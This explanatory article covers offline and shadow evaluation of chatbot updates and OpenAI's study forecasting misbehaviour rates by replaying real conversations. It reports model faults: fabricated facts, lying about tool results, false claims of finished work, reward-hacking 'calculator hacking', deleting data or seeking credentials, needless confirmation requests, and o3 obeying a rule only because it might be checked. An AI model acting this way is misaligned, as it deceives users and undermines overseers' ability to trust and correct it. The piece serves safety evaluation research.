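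Shadow testing has the same limit, since the user's next message responds to the deployed model's reply, not the shadow model's. Dialogue researchers have known about this problem for years. *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the mixture of recorded user messages and new system replies a "pseudo-dialogue", and criticises standard scores for ignoring mismatches between the two.

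Earlier replies also affect a model directly, because it reads them before writing the next one. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed the user messages from 2,973 conversations after replacing every assistant reply but the last with the word "Acknowledged". Scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, a small effect that was unevenly spread. Of 237 conversations chosen because the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once, 63.7 per cent contained at least one earlier reply whose replacement improved the final result. Some of that improvement may come from generating the later replies again. Because the user messages stayed fixed, the figures leave out any change in what the user would have said.

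The mismatch grows with the length of the conversation. Suppose the candidate departs materially from the deployed model at 30 per cent of replies, where "materially" means enough to change what a user would say next. Before the fifth reply there have been four earlier ones. If the chance of a departure is the same each time, the share of histories that the candidate might have produced itself is

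0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24.

At the fifth reply, about 24 per cent of the recorded histories still match what the candidate would have produced, and by the tenth only 4 per cent do. If the candidate departed from the recording at only 5 per cent of replies, 81 per cent would still match at the fifth. Replay is therefore much safer to rely on for a small update than for a new model.

Discarding the histories that no longer fit does not solve the problem. Two models are more likely to agree on easy questions, so the remaining conversations would be atypical and make the candidate look better than it is. This kind of matching does work under strict conditions. In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) studied news recommendations at Yahoo and kept only the recorded visits in which the new algorithm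 would have picked the article the visitor saw. They called this method "replay", in a narrower sense than the one used here, and proved that it gives an unbiased estimate if the old system picked articles uniformly at random. With 20 articles to choose from, it keeps about one visit in 20. A chatbot has more possible replies than anyone could list, and it doesn't choose among them uniformly.

### Reweighting the recorded conversations

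A more general correction keeps every conversation but counts some more heavily than others. It is called importance weighting. Let *y* be 1 if a recorded conversation ended badly and 0 if it did not. The weight *w* of a conversation is the probability that it would occur with the candidate, divided by the probability that it would occur with the deployed model. Over *n* recorded conversations, the estimated rate of bad endings under the candidate is

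(*w*₁*y*₁ + *w*₂*y*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*y*ₙ) / *n*.

A company can use recorded conversations to estimate how often a candidate model's conversations would end badly, without showing the candidate to anybody. Suppose the deployed model asked a follow-up question in 20 recorded conversations, one of which ended badly, and asked none in another 80, 12 of which ended badly. Its rate of bad endings is 13 per cent. If the candidate asks a follow-up question 40 per cent of the time but is otherwise identical, conversations with a question get a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2, and those without get 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The candidate's estimated rate is (1 × 2 + 12 × 0.75)/100, or 11 per cent.

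The method has an attractive property: the company needs no theory of how users behave. The probability of a whole conversation is a product of the probabilities of its parts. A user who has read the same text responds in the same way whichever model wrote it, so the user's parts appear both above and below the line and cancel. Only the models' parts remain. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each. Let *p* be the probability that the deployed model gave to a token it wrote, and *q* the probability that the candidate gives to the same token after the same history. For a conversation containing *k* such tokens,

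*w* = (*q*₁/*p*₁) × (*q*₂/*p*₂) × … × (*q*ₖ/*p*ₖ).

One requirement is that the deployed model has sometimes done what the candidate does. If the deployed model never recommended a certain medicine and the candidate often would, no recorded conversation shows what happens after that recommendation, and weighting the conversations differently can't supply the missing evidence.

The method works well where the old system varied a single setting at random. On 22 million pages of Bing results, Bottou and colleagues randomly varied the threshold an advertisement had to clear to appear in a prominent position. They used weights to estimate the effect of lowering the thresholds by about 18 per cent, and the estimates closely matched measurements from separate pages where the thresholds really were lower. Each page involved one random number and so one ratio, whereas a long conversation involves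 thousands.

Multiplying so many ratios makes the weights very unequal. Suppose the two models are very similar, so that each recorded token is, with equal chance, 10 per cent more likely or 10 per cent less likely under the candidate. The average squared ratio is then (1.1² + 0.9²)/2 = 1.01. If the tokens are independent, the average squared weight of a 1,000-token conversation is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. A standard rule of thumb divides the number of recorded conversations by this figure to find how many conversations with the candidate would be equally informative, so 21,000 recorded conversations are about as informative as one with the candidate. The typical weight is below 0.01, and fewer than one conversation in 1,000 carries half of the total weight. If the company's log contains none of these high-weight conversations, the estimate will be far too low, and the company will not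 be able to detect the error from the log.

This is a general result. Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) proved in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* that the mean squared error can double with every additional decision, and named dialogue systems among the applications at risk. One remedy is to discard conversations whose weight exceeds a cap. Bottou and colleagues show how to bound the error this introduces, but for long text the cap would remove most of the total weight. Guo and colleagues instead group many small decisions into a few large ones. For a chatbot, that could mean weighting by whether a reply asks a question or gives a warning, as in the example with 100 conversations. But this assumes that the exact wording doesn't affect how the user responds, which is doubtful for medical advice.

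Another remedy is to use only the ratio for the current token and ignore those before it, as researchers often do when they train language models on text from an older version of the model. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the trade-off: the full product of ratios corrects everything but varies enormously, and using the single ratio keeps the variance low by leaving the history uncorrected. Neither method gives a company a usable forecast of a ten-turn conversation.

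### One reply, a simulated user or a small trial

Since weighting fails on long conversations, a company has three practical options. The one that takes the fewest resources is to replay a single reply. The candidate writes the next reply to each prefix, and the company grades it and stops there, so no later recorded message has to fit the new reply. The company needs no weights, because the candidate writes its own reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's use of this method, which it calls a "single-turn approximation". In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. This is encouraging for faults that show up in one reply, but it is weaker evidence about harm that builds up over a conversation, because the graders labelled only the last reply.

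A single reply still follows a history that the deployed model wrote. *TurnWise* (2026) found that having a weaker model write the earlier replies changed the tested models' scores but usually not their ranking. One-reply replay may therefore be more reliable for deciding which of two candidates is safer than for estimating how often either will fail. In the ibuprofen example, it would expose the problem only if the company sampled the first message and told the grader to check whether the reply asked about other medicines.

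To test beyond the first reply without real people, the company can have another model play the user. The simulated user responds to what the candidate wrote, so the conversation stays coherent, but it may not react as a person would. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators work through the same 165 customer-service tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. The simulated customers were more polite, gave more details at the start and complained less. A simulated patient like this might well mention the warfarin in its first message, and the test would then not reveal the candidate's failure to ask about it.

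Better simulators may narrow this gap, but companies can't yet be sure which simulators are better. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions based on their findings, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested four sets of checks meant to distinguish good simulators from bad ones. All four missed a simulator that had been altered to favour one agent, even though the bias changed the agents' ranking.

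Only a live trial shows how people respond to the candidate. It is also the only one of the three that can hurt them, and it is slow. Bottou and colleagues say that a trial in advertising usually takes a couple of months and that the full change has to be built first. Tools for live trials are becoming easier to get. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) reports that the monitoring company Datadog now lets customers compare versions of an agent on live traffic. For higher-risk uses, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running the feature in shadow first. Where a feature directly influences what users do, it suggests a limited release with stopping criteria set in advance.

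A chatbot company running a live trial should assign each user to one model for the length of the trial. Google warns that a canary's response may change a client's next request, which the old version may then receive. If the company assigned each message at random, it would mix the two models within one conversation and reproduce the mismatch it was trying to avoid.

For most updates, it makes sense to use the options in order. One-reply replay can cover a very large number of real situations at no risk to users. Tests with simulated users can then indicate which long conversations are likely to go wrong, and a small live trial can check whether they do. The trial matters most when the update changes how the chatbot conducts a conversation, for example by asking fewer questions, because recorded messages are least informative about such changes.

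### Three hard cases

A company may replay a model on its own past traffic, which still counts as replay and can reveal faults in the test. Because the same model produced the histories, if the replayed misbehaviour rate differs from the recorded one by more than chance, the cause must lie in the test, such as a missing tool or a different system prompt. Williams and colleagues use such a comparison to separate these errors from those caused by unsuitable prefixes. Even here, only the first new reply is safe to use, because outputs vary and the next recorded message may not fit the new reply.

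Replaying an old incident with new safeguards is limited in a different way, because the recording can't show how the user would have reacted to them. Suppose a user coaxed the chatbot over six messages into explaining how to misuse a prescription drug, and the company has since added a filter that checks each message before it reaches the model. The filter changes nothing until it blocks a message, so the recording matches exactly what would have happened up to that point. If it blocks the fourth message, the company knows that this attempt would have failed there, but not whether the user would have given up or rephrased the request. Because the company already knows which messages led to harm, the test is also a very small backtest of the filter.

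A filter that blocked every message would also pass this test, so the company has to run the filter on ordinary traffic too. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a shadow test of a monitor built to catch fabricated content from an agent. On its first live run, the monitor raised a false alarm over star ratings, which legitimately repeat in about ten of the agent's sources. The developers fixed the rule that day and reran their offline tests, in which the monitor still caught all six bad cases and flagged none of the four good ones. It then ran for 26 days without raising an alarm. This is good evidence that the false alarm was gone, but little evidence of whether the monitor would catch a real fabrication.

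Shadow testing has to hold back every action that would affect anyone, as well as the text the user would see. If a shadow agent's emails are actually sent, the recipients become part of a live release without being told, even if the agent's own user sees nothing. Google similarly warns that artificial test traffic in a billing system might charge real customers.

The usual solution is to record the action the shadow agent proposes without carrying it out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this for systems that control communication networks. In its method, a proposal's score is its predicted cost minus that of the deployed controller's action. An email agent's proposal is also useful to observe, but the agent then waits for a confirmation that never comes. The company can end the test there or supply a confirmation using a tool simulator, a model that generates plausible replies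 to tool calls.

If a shadow test continues on the live inbox, both agents see replies to the deployed agent's emails. Suppose the deployed agent asks a supplier for a lower price, where the shadow agent would have accepted the first offer. When the supplier refuses, the shadow agent has to continue a negotiation it would not have started, so its next email is weak evidence of how it would behave if it were deployed.

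## Forecasting misbehaviour by replaying past conversations

Replaying one reply shows how a candidate model responds to a real message. By sampling such messages fairly and counting the faulty replies, a company can forecast how often the candidate will misbehave after release, and check the forecast later. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation. It grew out of a December 2025 post on the company's alignment blog by Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll about "production evaluations", or tests made from real conversations.

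The June 2026 paper by Williams and colleagues is the largest public study of the method. Its forecasts usually got the direction right when a kind of misbehaviour became much more or less common. But averaged over all kinds, they were no more accurate than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

### The five steps

GPT-5.4 followed GPT-5.2 as a reasoning model in ChatGPT in March 2026. To forecast its behaviour, the researchers first drew user messages from conversations with GPT-5.2, giving every eligible message the same chance of selection. Common requests therefore appeared in the sample more often than unusual ones, as in real use. Each message and the conversation before it formed a prefix.

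Next, GPT-5.4 replied to each prefix in an environment built to resemble the live product. In the third step, an automated audit searched the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers had not yet listed.

The researchers then added any important new kind of misbehaviour to their list, wrote grading instructions for each entry, and made no further changes to the instructions. The forecast for each kind was the share of replies that a grader labelled as that kind. If the grader labelled 20 replies in 100,000 as hateful, the forecast was 20 hateful replies per 100,000 assistant turns.

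In the last step, after GPT-5.4's release, the researchers ran the same graders on its real conversations. They checked whether any important misbehaviour had appeared that was not on the list, whether each listed kind had become more or less common as forecast, and how close the forecast rates were to the actual ones. Most safety tests have no equivalent step. A score of 95 per cent on a set of difficult prompts, for example, is not a forecast of behaviour in ordinary use, so data from ordinary use cannot prove it wrong.

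### Conversations, categories and graders

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments: roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. They date from August 2025 to March 2026, and all came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded temporary chats, OpenAI's own staff, business accounts, the programming assistant Codex, and traffic from other companies' software. They also excluded conversations with attached files because their software couldn't process them. The results therefore apply mainly to ordinary text conversations with consumers.

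The list had 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered content OpenAI does not allow, such as harassment, help with violent crime, and replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine covered what OpenAI calls misalignment, and most were forms of deception. In "fabricated facts", for example, the model presents something as true although its chain of thought indicates otherwise. In "misrepresenting work completion", it claims to have finished a task when it has not. The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, an earlier OpenAI model. For misalignment, it read the chain of thought as well as the reply.

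All of these faults were rare. In GPT-5.4's real conversations, the most common was fabricating facts, which occurred in 322 of every 100,000 turns. Unsafe replies about self-harm occurred in fewer than 4 per 100,000.

The researchers made forecasts for three releases, each time using conversations with the preceding model. They made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts when the outcomes already existed. They fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes only for GPT-5.4.

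### Two simpler forecasts

A forecasting method is worth the effort only if it predicts better than simpler methods. The simplest is to assume that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the old one, which requires no access to the new model. If GPT-5.2 lied about its tools in 65 of every 100,000 turns, this baseline predicts the same rate for GPT-5.4.

The other baseline came from tests that OpenAI already published in its system cards. These consist of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, so they are deliberately difficult. They yield a direction easily enough: if the new model fails more of the prompts than the old one, the baseline predicts a rise. Turning a failure rate on difficult prompts into a rate in ordinary use takes an extra step. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted the line

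log *q* = *α* log *x* + *β*,

where *x* is the share of difficult prompts that a model fails and *q* is its misbehaviour rate in use. They then put GPT-5.4's failure rate into the equation. Only three earlier models were available, so each line rested on three points, which is very few for estimating two unknowns. The difficult prompts also covered only nine of the 20 categories, all of them disallowed content.

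### Rises and falls

At its simplest, a forecast can inform a release decision by predicting whether a fault will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues first looked at the nine categories that had difficult prompts. Over the three releases, the actual rate in these categories changed 13 times by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and difficult prompts correctly predicted seven. Across all 20 categories, simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84 per cent of changes that large.

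The one miss among the 13 was sexual content in the move from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. The simulated rate fell from 56 to 38 per 100,000 turns, while the actual rate rose from 53 to 89. Testing on difficult prompts also wrongly suggested a fall, since GPT-5.2 failed fewer of them than GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues don't explain the miss. The simulation was close for GPT-5.1 (56 against an actual 53), so the cause was probably something that changed with GPT-5.2, such as its users' requests or how the test environment handled it.

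Simulation's score of 12 against seven for difficult prompts makes the difficult prompts look somewhat worse than they were. Three of their six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the test predicted neither a rise nor a fall. In the ten cases where difficult prompts did give a prediction, they were right seven times and simulation was right nine times. Only four of the 13 changes belong to GPT-5.4, the release with forecasts fixed in advance, and simulation predicted all four correctly.

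Neither method predicted the direction of small changes much better than chance. Of the 14 changes in the rate by less than a factor of 1.5, simulation got the direction right for eight and difficult prompts for nine. This is a minor weakness in itself because small changes seldom matter, but nobody knows before release which changes will be large.

A release team does know how large a change the simulation predicts. In the published figures, which are rounded, simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases, and the actual rate moved in the predicted direction in ten of them. This is a fairer guide to what a team could expect, and it is still a good result. However, one of the ten predictions was right only about the direction. Simulation predicted that unsafe replies about self-harm would fall by more than four-fifths from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but they fell by about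 a tenth.

### How close the rates came

Williams and colleagues measure multiplicative error, which is the forecast divided by the outcome or the outcome divided by the forecast, whichever is larger. An error of 2× means the forecast was either twice or half the actual rate. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of 1.5×. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a 1.5× error means a forecast of 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), the correlation between forecast and actual rates, measured on a logarithmic scale, was 0.91 out of a maximum of 1.

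Both figures are less impressive than they seem. Rates differ far more between categories than between one model and the next, so a forecast can achieve a high correlation just by reflecting that fabricated facts are common and unsafe replies about self-harm are rare. For GPT-5.4, the correlation with the published rates works out at about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and about 0.87 if GPT-5.2's old rates are used as the forecast instead. The median error is about 1.5× for both.

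The table gives the GPT-5.4 results for seven of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 turns. The old rate is also the forecast that assumes no change.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast by simulation | GPT-5.4, actual | Error if assuming no change | Error of simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 3.2× | 1.0× |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 2.6× | 1.3× |
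| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 2.2× | 1.6× |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.0× | 1.4× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.1× | 1.7× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 3.2× | 21× |

The method did best at forecasting lying about tools, which covers replies in which the model misstates what a tool returned or invents a result. Such replies became more than three times as common with GPT-5.4. There was no sign of this increase in GPT-5.2's record, but the simulation's forecast was within 5 per cent of the actual rate. For fabricated facts, GPT-5.2's record was the better predictor, since the rate rose by a fifth and the simulation had predicted that it would fall by half.

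To compare the methods over all categories, the researchers chose a score in advance. Suppose the graders check *N* turns and find *K* cases of a fault, and the forecast was a probability *p* per turn. The score is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

and lower is better. It measures how surprising the outcome would be to somebody who believed the forecast. The researchers calculated it for simulation and for the old rates in every category, and averaged the differences.

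Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. If the two methods were equally good, each category's difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. To test how easily chance could produce the result, the researchers therefore tried every combination of plus and minus signs for the 20 differences, just over a million in all. Simulation did at least as well as it really had in about 66 per cent of them (*p* = 0.66), so the study does not support the claim that simulation beats an assumption of no change.

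A few common faults dominate this average, because the score penalises an error of the same multiple more heavily when the fault is common. Simulation's 2.5× error on fabricated facts was penalised more than its 21× error on calculator hacking. It gained almost exactly as much on lying about tools as it lost on fabricated facts, and it would have had the better average without fabricated facts. Removing the worst case afterwards would improve any average, so this doesn't overturn the result, but it does show that the result depends on very few categories. The choice of score is also debatable, because Williams and colleagues write that they care most about large multiples, yet the score they registered depends heavily on absolute numbers.

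They offer two reasons for the result. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which favours a forecast of no change, and the simulation had a consistent bias that hurt its accuracy most where rates had changed little. Simulation had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, and in three of the other nine. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison on large changes is partly decided in advance, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least 1.5× in each of those categories.

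OpenAI's announcement gives the favourable comparison for large changes but leaves out the overall one, and news coverage did the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that simulation got 92 per cent of directions right (12 out of 13) and standard tests 54 per cent (seven out of 13), but not that GPT-5.2's old rates did as well as simulation overall.

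Simulation did better against the difficult-prompt baseline. It scored better in six of nine categories, and its average score was also better (*p* = 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05). Most of the advantage came from three categories. In two of them, extremism and non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 had failed none of the difficult prompts, so the fitted lines gave forecasts far below the actual rates. For non-violent wrongdoing, the baseline forecast 0.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 11.4. This is a real weakness of difficult prompts, because a test that a model passes completely can't show how often the model fails in use. But a baseline that used data from more than three earlier models might have forecast better.

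### When the forecasts were fixed

Researchers who already know an outcome can adjust a forecasting method until it fits, often without meaning to. To guard against this, Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts, scoring rule and three hypotheses on the Open Science Framework, a public website that records when researchers file a plan. The hypotheses were that simulation would forecast better than the old model's rates, that it would forecast better than difficult prompts, and that no new kind of misalignment would appear above a set frequency.

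The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026. After GPT-5.4's release it made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April it filed new forecasts. By its account, nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The outcomes came from conversations between 12 and 26 March, so this data already existed when the team revised its forecasts. The website can show when the team filed each version, but not when anyone first saw the data.

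The researchers then made two corrections, both after they had seen the outcomes. Fixing a programming error in the estimates from difficult prompts made that baseline stronger. They also corrected GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, which was 267.7 per 100,000 turns but had been miscopied as 74 when they registered it. To their credit, they reported both errors even though the errors had favoured simulation. For each stage, the table gives the number of categories in which simulation had the better score and the *p*-value for the average.

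| Forecasts | Against the old model's rates | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20, *p* = 0.64 | 7 of 9, *p* = 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20, *p* = 0.20 | 8 of 9, *p* = 0.006 |
| Final, after the corrections | 11 of 20, *p* = 0.66 | 6 of 9, *p* = 0.047 |

The miscopied number alone explains why simulation's average went from slightly better than the old rates in April to slightly worse in the final version. Simulation still beat difficult prompts after the number was corrected, but Williams and colleagues say this result no longer counts as confirming the hypothesis, because they changed the analysis after seeing the outcomes.

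The first row matters most for governance because only those forecasts could have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4. They did not beat either baseline by more than chance could explain. The April forecasts show what a better simulation might have predicted, but the improvement was uneven. In March, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gave a harassment forecast equivalent to 47 cases per 100,000 turns. The revised forecast was 36.5 and the actual rate was 63.4, so if the figures are comparable, the revision made this forecast worse.

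### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking provides the best evidence for the audit, but it is also the behaviour that the study forecast worst. It occurs when a ChatGPT model uses its web search tool, the browser, to do a sum and then behaves as though it had searched the web. A user who asks how much a loan will cost might think the answer comes from a source when the model has looked nothing up.

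OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn the reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) write that GPT-5.1 had learned to call the search tool superficially. They do not discuss the cause, but training that rewarded searches without checking their content could produce such a habit.

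Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, in late 2025. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT over the four deployments, and in GPT-5.1 it was more common than any other misalignment they measured. They later had GPT-5.1 reply to prefixes from conversations with GPT-5, and their automated audit of the replies identified calculator hacking. This shows that replay can reveal a fault that is absent from the recorded conversations, because the new model can misbehave in response to the ordinary requests they contain.

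The finding would have been stronger if it had come before the release, because the researchers already knew what there was to find. It also concerned only one, fairly common behaviour, and the researchers themselves call the evidence limited. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new kind of misalignment, as they had predicted, so this release provided no second test of whether the method would catch one.

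By then calculator hacking was on the list of behaviours whose rates the simulation had to forecast. GPT-5.2 had done it in 11 of every 100,000 turns. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7, which would have nearly eliminated the problem, but the actual rate was 35.2, about three times GPT-5.2's rate. A company that trusted the forecast might have stopped working on a fault that was getting worse. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method as it stands.

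### Two sources of error

A forecast of this kind can be wrong because the test environment differs from the real product, or because people send the new model different messages from those they sent the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error after the release by running another simulation, in which GPT-5.4 replied to prefixes from its own real conversations.

Let *F* be the original forecast, in which GPT-5.4 replied to GPT-5.2's prefixes. Let *S* be the rate in the additional simulation and *A* the actual rate. Then

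*F*/*A* = (*F*/*S*) × (*S*/*A*).

*F* and *S* come from the same model in the same test environment, so any difference between them beyond chance is due to the prefixes. Any such difference between *S* and *A* is due to the environment. The two errors can cancel each other out: if the old prefixes halve the simulated rate and a faulty environment doubles it, the forecast will look perfect, but the next forecast may be badly wrong.

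The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by only about 2.5×. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by 21×, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product, which they say they have since corrected. It makes sense that this difference would badly distort the forecast for a fault involving the browser tool, because a model can misuse a tool in a test only if the tool works there as it does in the product. Simulating tools realistically is a larger problem for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one task.

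This is better for the method than the reverse result would have been, because engineers can make a test environment more like the product, but they can't collect messages that users haven't written yet. The result may not hold for every release, though. The four models were closely related and used in the same product, so their users had little reason to change what they asked. If a new model came with a new tool, people would bring it tasks that don't appear in the old conversations, and the error from prefixes could be much larger. The researchers warn that their results are no evidence about such changes. For ordinary updates, they think sampling only the most recent conversations would help.

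A company can't calculate *S* before release, because the new model has no real conversations yet, but it can replay the old model on that model's own conversations. For harassment, the simulated rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 per 100,000 turns, about a third below the actual rate of 56.0. The simulation was too low again for GPT-5.4, so the GPT-5.2 result would have been a useful warning.

One way to correct a forecast is to apply the simulated percentage change to the old model's actual rate, but this works only when the environment distorts the results for both models in the same way. In the simulation, harassment fell by 3 per cent, from 37.6 to 36.5. Taking 3 per cent off the old model's actual rate of 56.0 gives 54.4, which is much closer to the new model's actual rate of 63.4 than the original forecast was. For non-violent wrongdoing, the same correction would have lowered the forecast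 from 12.0 to 8.0, further from the actual rate of 11.4.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has kept using the method in its system cards, with some changes. In March, it presented the GPT-5.4 forecasts as a pilot, meant mainly to check for worrying deterioration, and concluded that very significant increases were unlikely. Lying about tools, calculator hacking and extremism then became at least three times as common. All three remained rare, and OpenAI had not said what size of increase would count as very significant, so it is hard to say whether the conclusion was wrong.

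OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April, called the method "still experimental" and acknowledged that its estimates sometimes had significant biases. The method predicted more fabricated facts from GPT-5.5 than from GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspected that some of these were false alarms caused by the software that removes personal details from conversations before replay. If so, the privacy protection interfered with the measurement of fabricated facts, the same category that had most reduced the accuracy of the GPT-5.4 results.

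OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the July forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models released together. OpenAI now compared simulations of the new and old models, so that faults in the environment would affect both. It predicted that Sol would produce about 40 per cent more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and make about 30 per cent fewer false claims to have finished a task. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, the median error was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misalignment. Most of the errors for disallowed content were small enough to be chance, but several of those for misalignment were too large.

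In that system card, OpenAI reports seeing no calculator hacking in the simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The behaviour may have disappeared, but the simulation had also nearly missed it in GPT-5.4. A low simulated rate of calculator hacking is reassuring only if the same simulation can reproduce the behaviour in a model known to have it, which a median error over many categories does not show.

OpenAI did not complete the fifth step for GPT-5.5. It had changed the simulation so much since April that it could no longer compare GPT-5.5's actual rates fairly with its forecasts, and it promised to make such checks possible in future. The harassment forecasts in the system cards were equivalent to 47 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, 56 for GPT-5.5 and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast rate fell by more than four-fifths between April and July. But when OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol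 in the same way in July, it found no significant difference in harassment. Most of the fall must therefore come from changes in the measurement or in the sampled conversations.

A company that improves its simulation can solve this problem fairly simply by keeping the old graders and software until it has checked the forecasts it made with them, and by running both versions side by side for one release. Without that overlap, with each improvement it loses the record that would show whether its forecasts are reliable.

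OpenAI also replays work that its employees have given to coding agents. A monitor grades the severity of each fault in these replays from 0 to 4. Level 3 is for actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The replays for GPT-5.6 Sol showed more level-3 actions than those for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's real use inside the company. The agreement is encouraging, but it isn't a clean test of a forecast, because some of the replayed tasks came from employees who were already using an almost finished version of the model.

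The most recent of these comparisons, from September, is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's replies at level 3 or above and 73 of Sol's, a difference too large to be chance. But it flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials. Astra's chain of thought also showed signs of evaluation awareness in more of the replayed tasks than Sol's, which makes it harder to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

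## How closely a replay matches real use

A replay works as a forecast only if the candidate model behaves as it would with real users. The model may recognise the test and change its behaviour, or its tools may respond differently than they would in real use. OpenAI has good evidence that GPT-5.2 found replayed chats no more test-like than real ones. This is weaker evidence about newer models, and it doesn't show that a model behaves the same way in both settings. Agents are harder to replay than chats because they do most of their work through tools.

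### Three ways to measure awareness

Evaluation awareness includes an ability to tell tests from real use and a tendency to think about the difference unprompted. Researchers measure the ability by showing a model a finished transcript and asking whether it comes from a test. They measure the tendency by having another model search the first model's chain of thought for statements such as "this looks like a test".

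A broader measure covers metagaming, which is reasoning about graders, rewards or monitoring that lie outside the scenario the model has been given. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes a test in which an unfinished version of its o3 model was told not to use code for intermediate calculations. The model considered using code anyway, then decided against it because anyone inspecting the conversation would notice. This counts as metagaming whether or not the model believed it was in a test. Metagaming matters because a model that follows rules only when it expects to be checked may break them at other times.

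The measures can change independently. During one stretch of o3's training, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests that the model identified as tests in its chain of thought rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. (Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.) The model's ability to tell tests from real use when asked did not improve significantly, so it had apparently become more inclined to think about tests.

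### GPT-5.2 in chats, replays and tests

Williams and colleagues applied all three measures to GPT-5.2. They compared its real ChatGPT conversations with six groups of conventional tests and with replays, in which it answered prefixes from its own past conversations. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 took the measurements. The table gives the share of transcripts that met each description.

| Source of transcripts | Classed as a test when asked | Chain of thought mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
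|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replays | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (question answering) | 98.9% | 0% | 0.84% |

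The detector recognised some tests, so its low figure for replays does not come from labelling every conversation real. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

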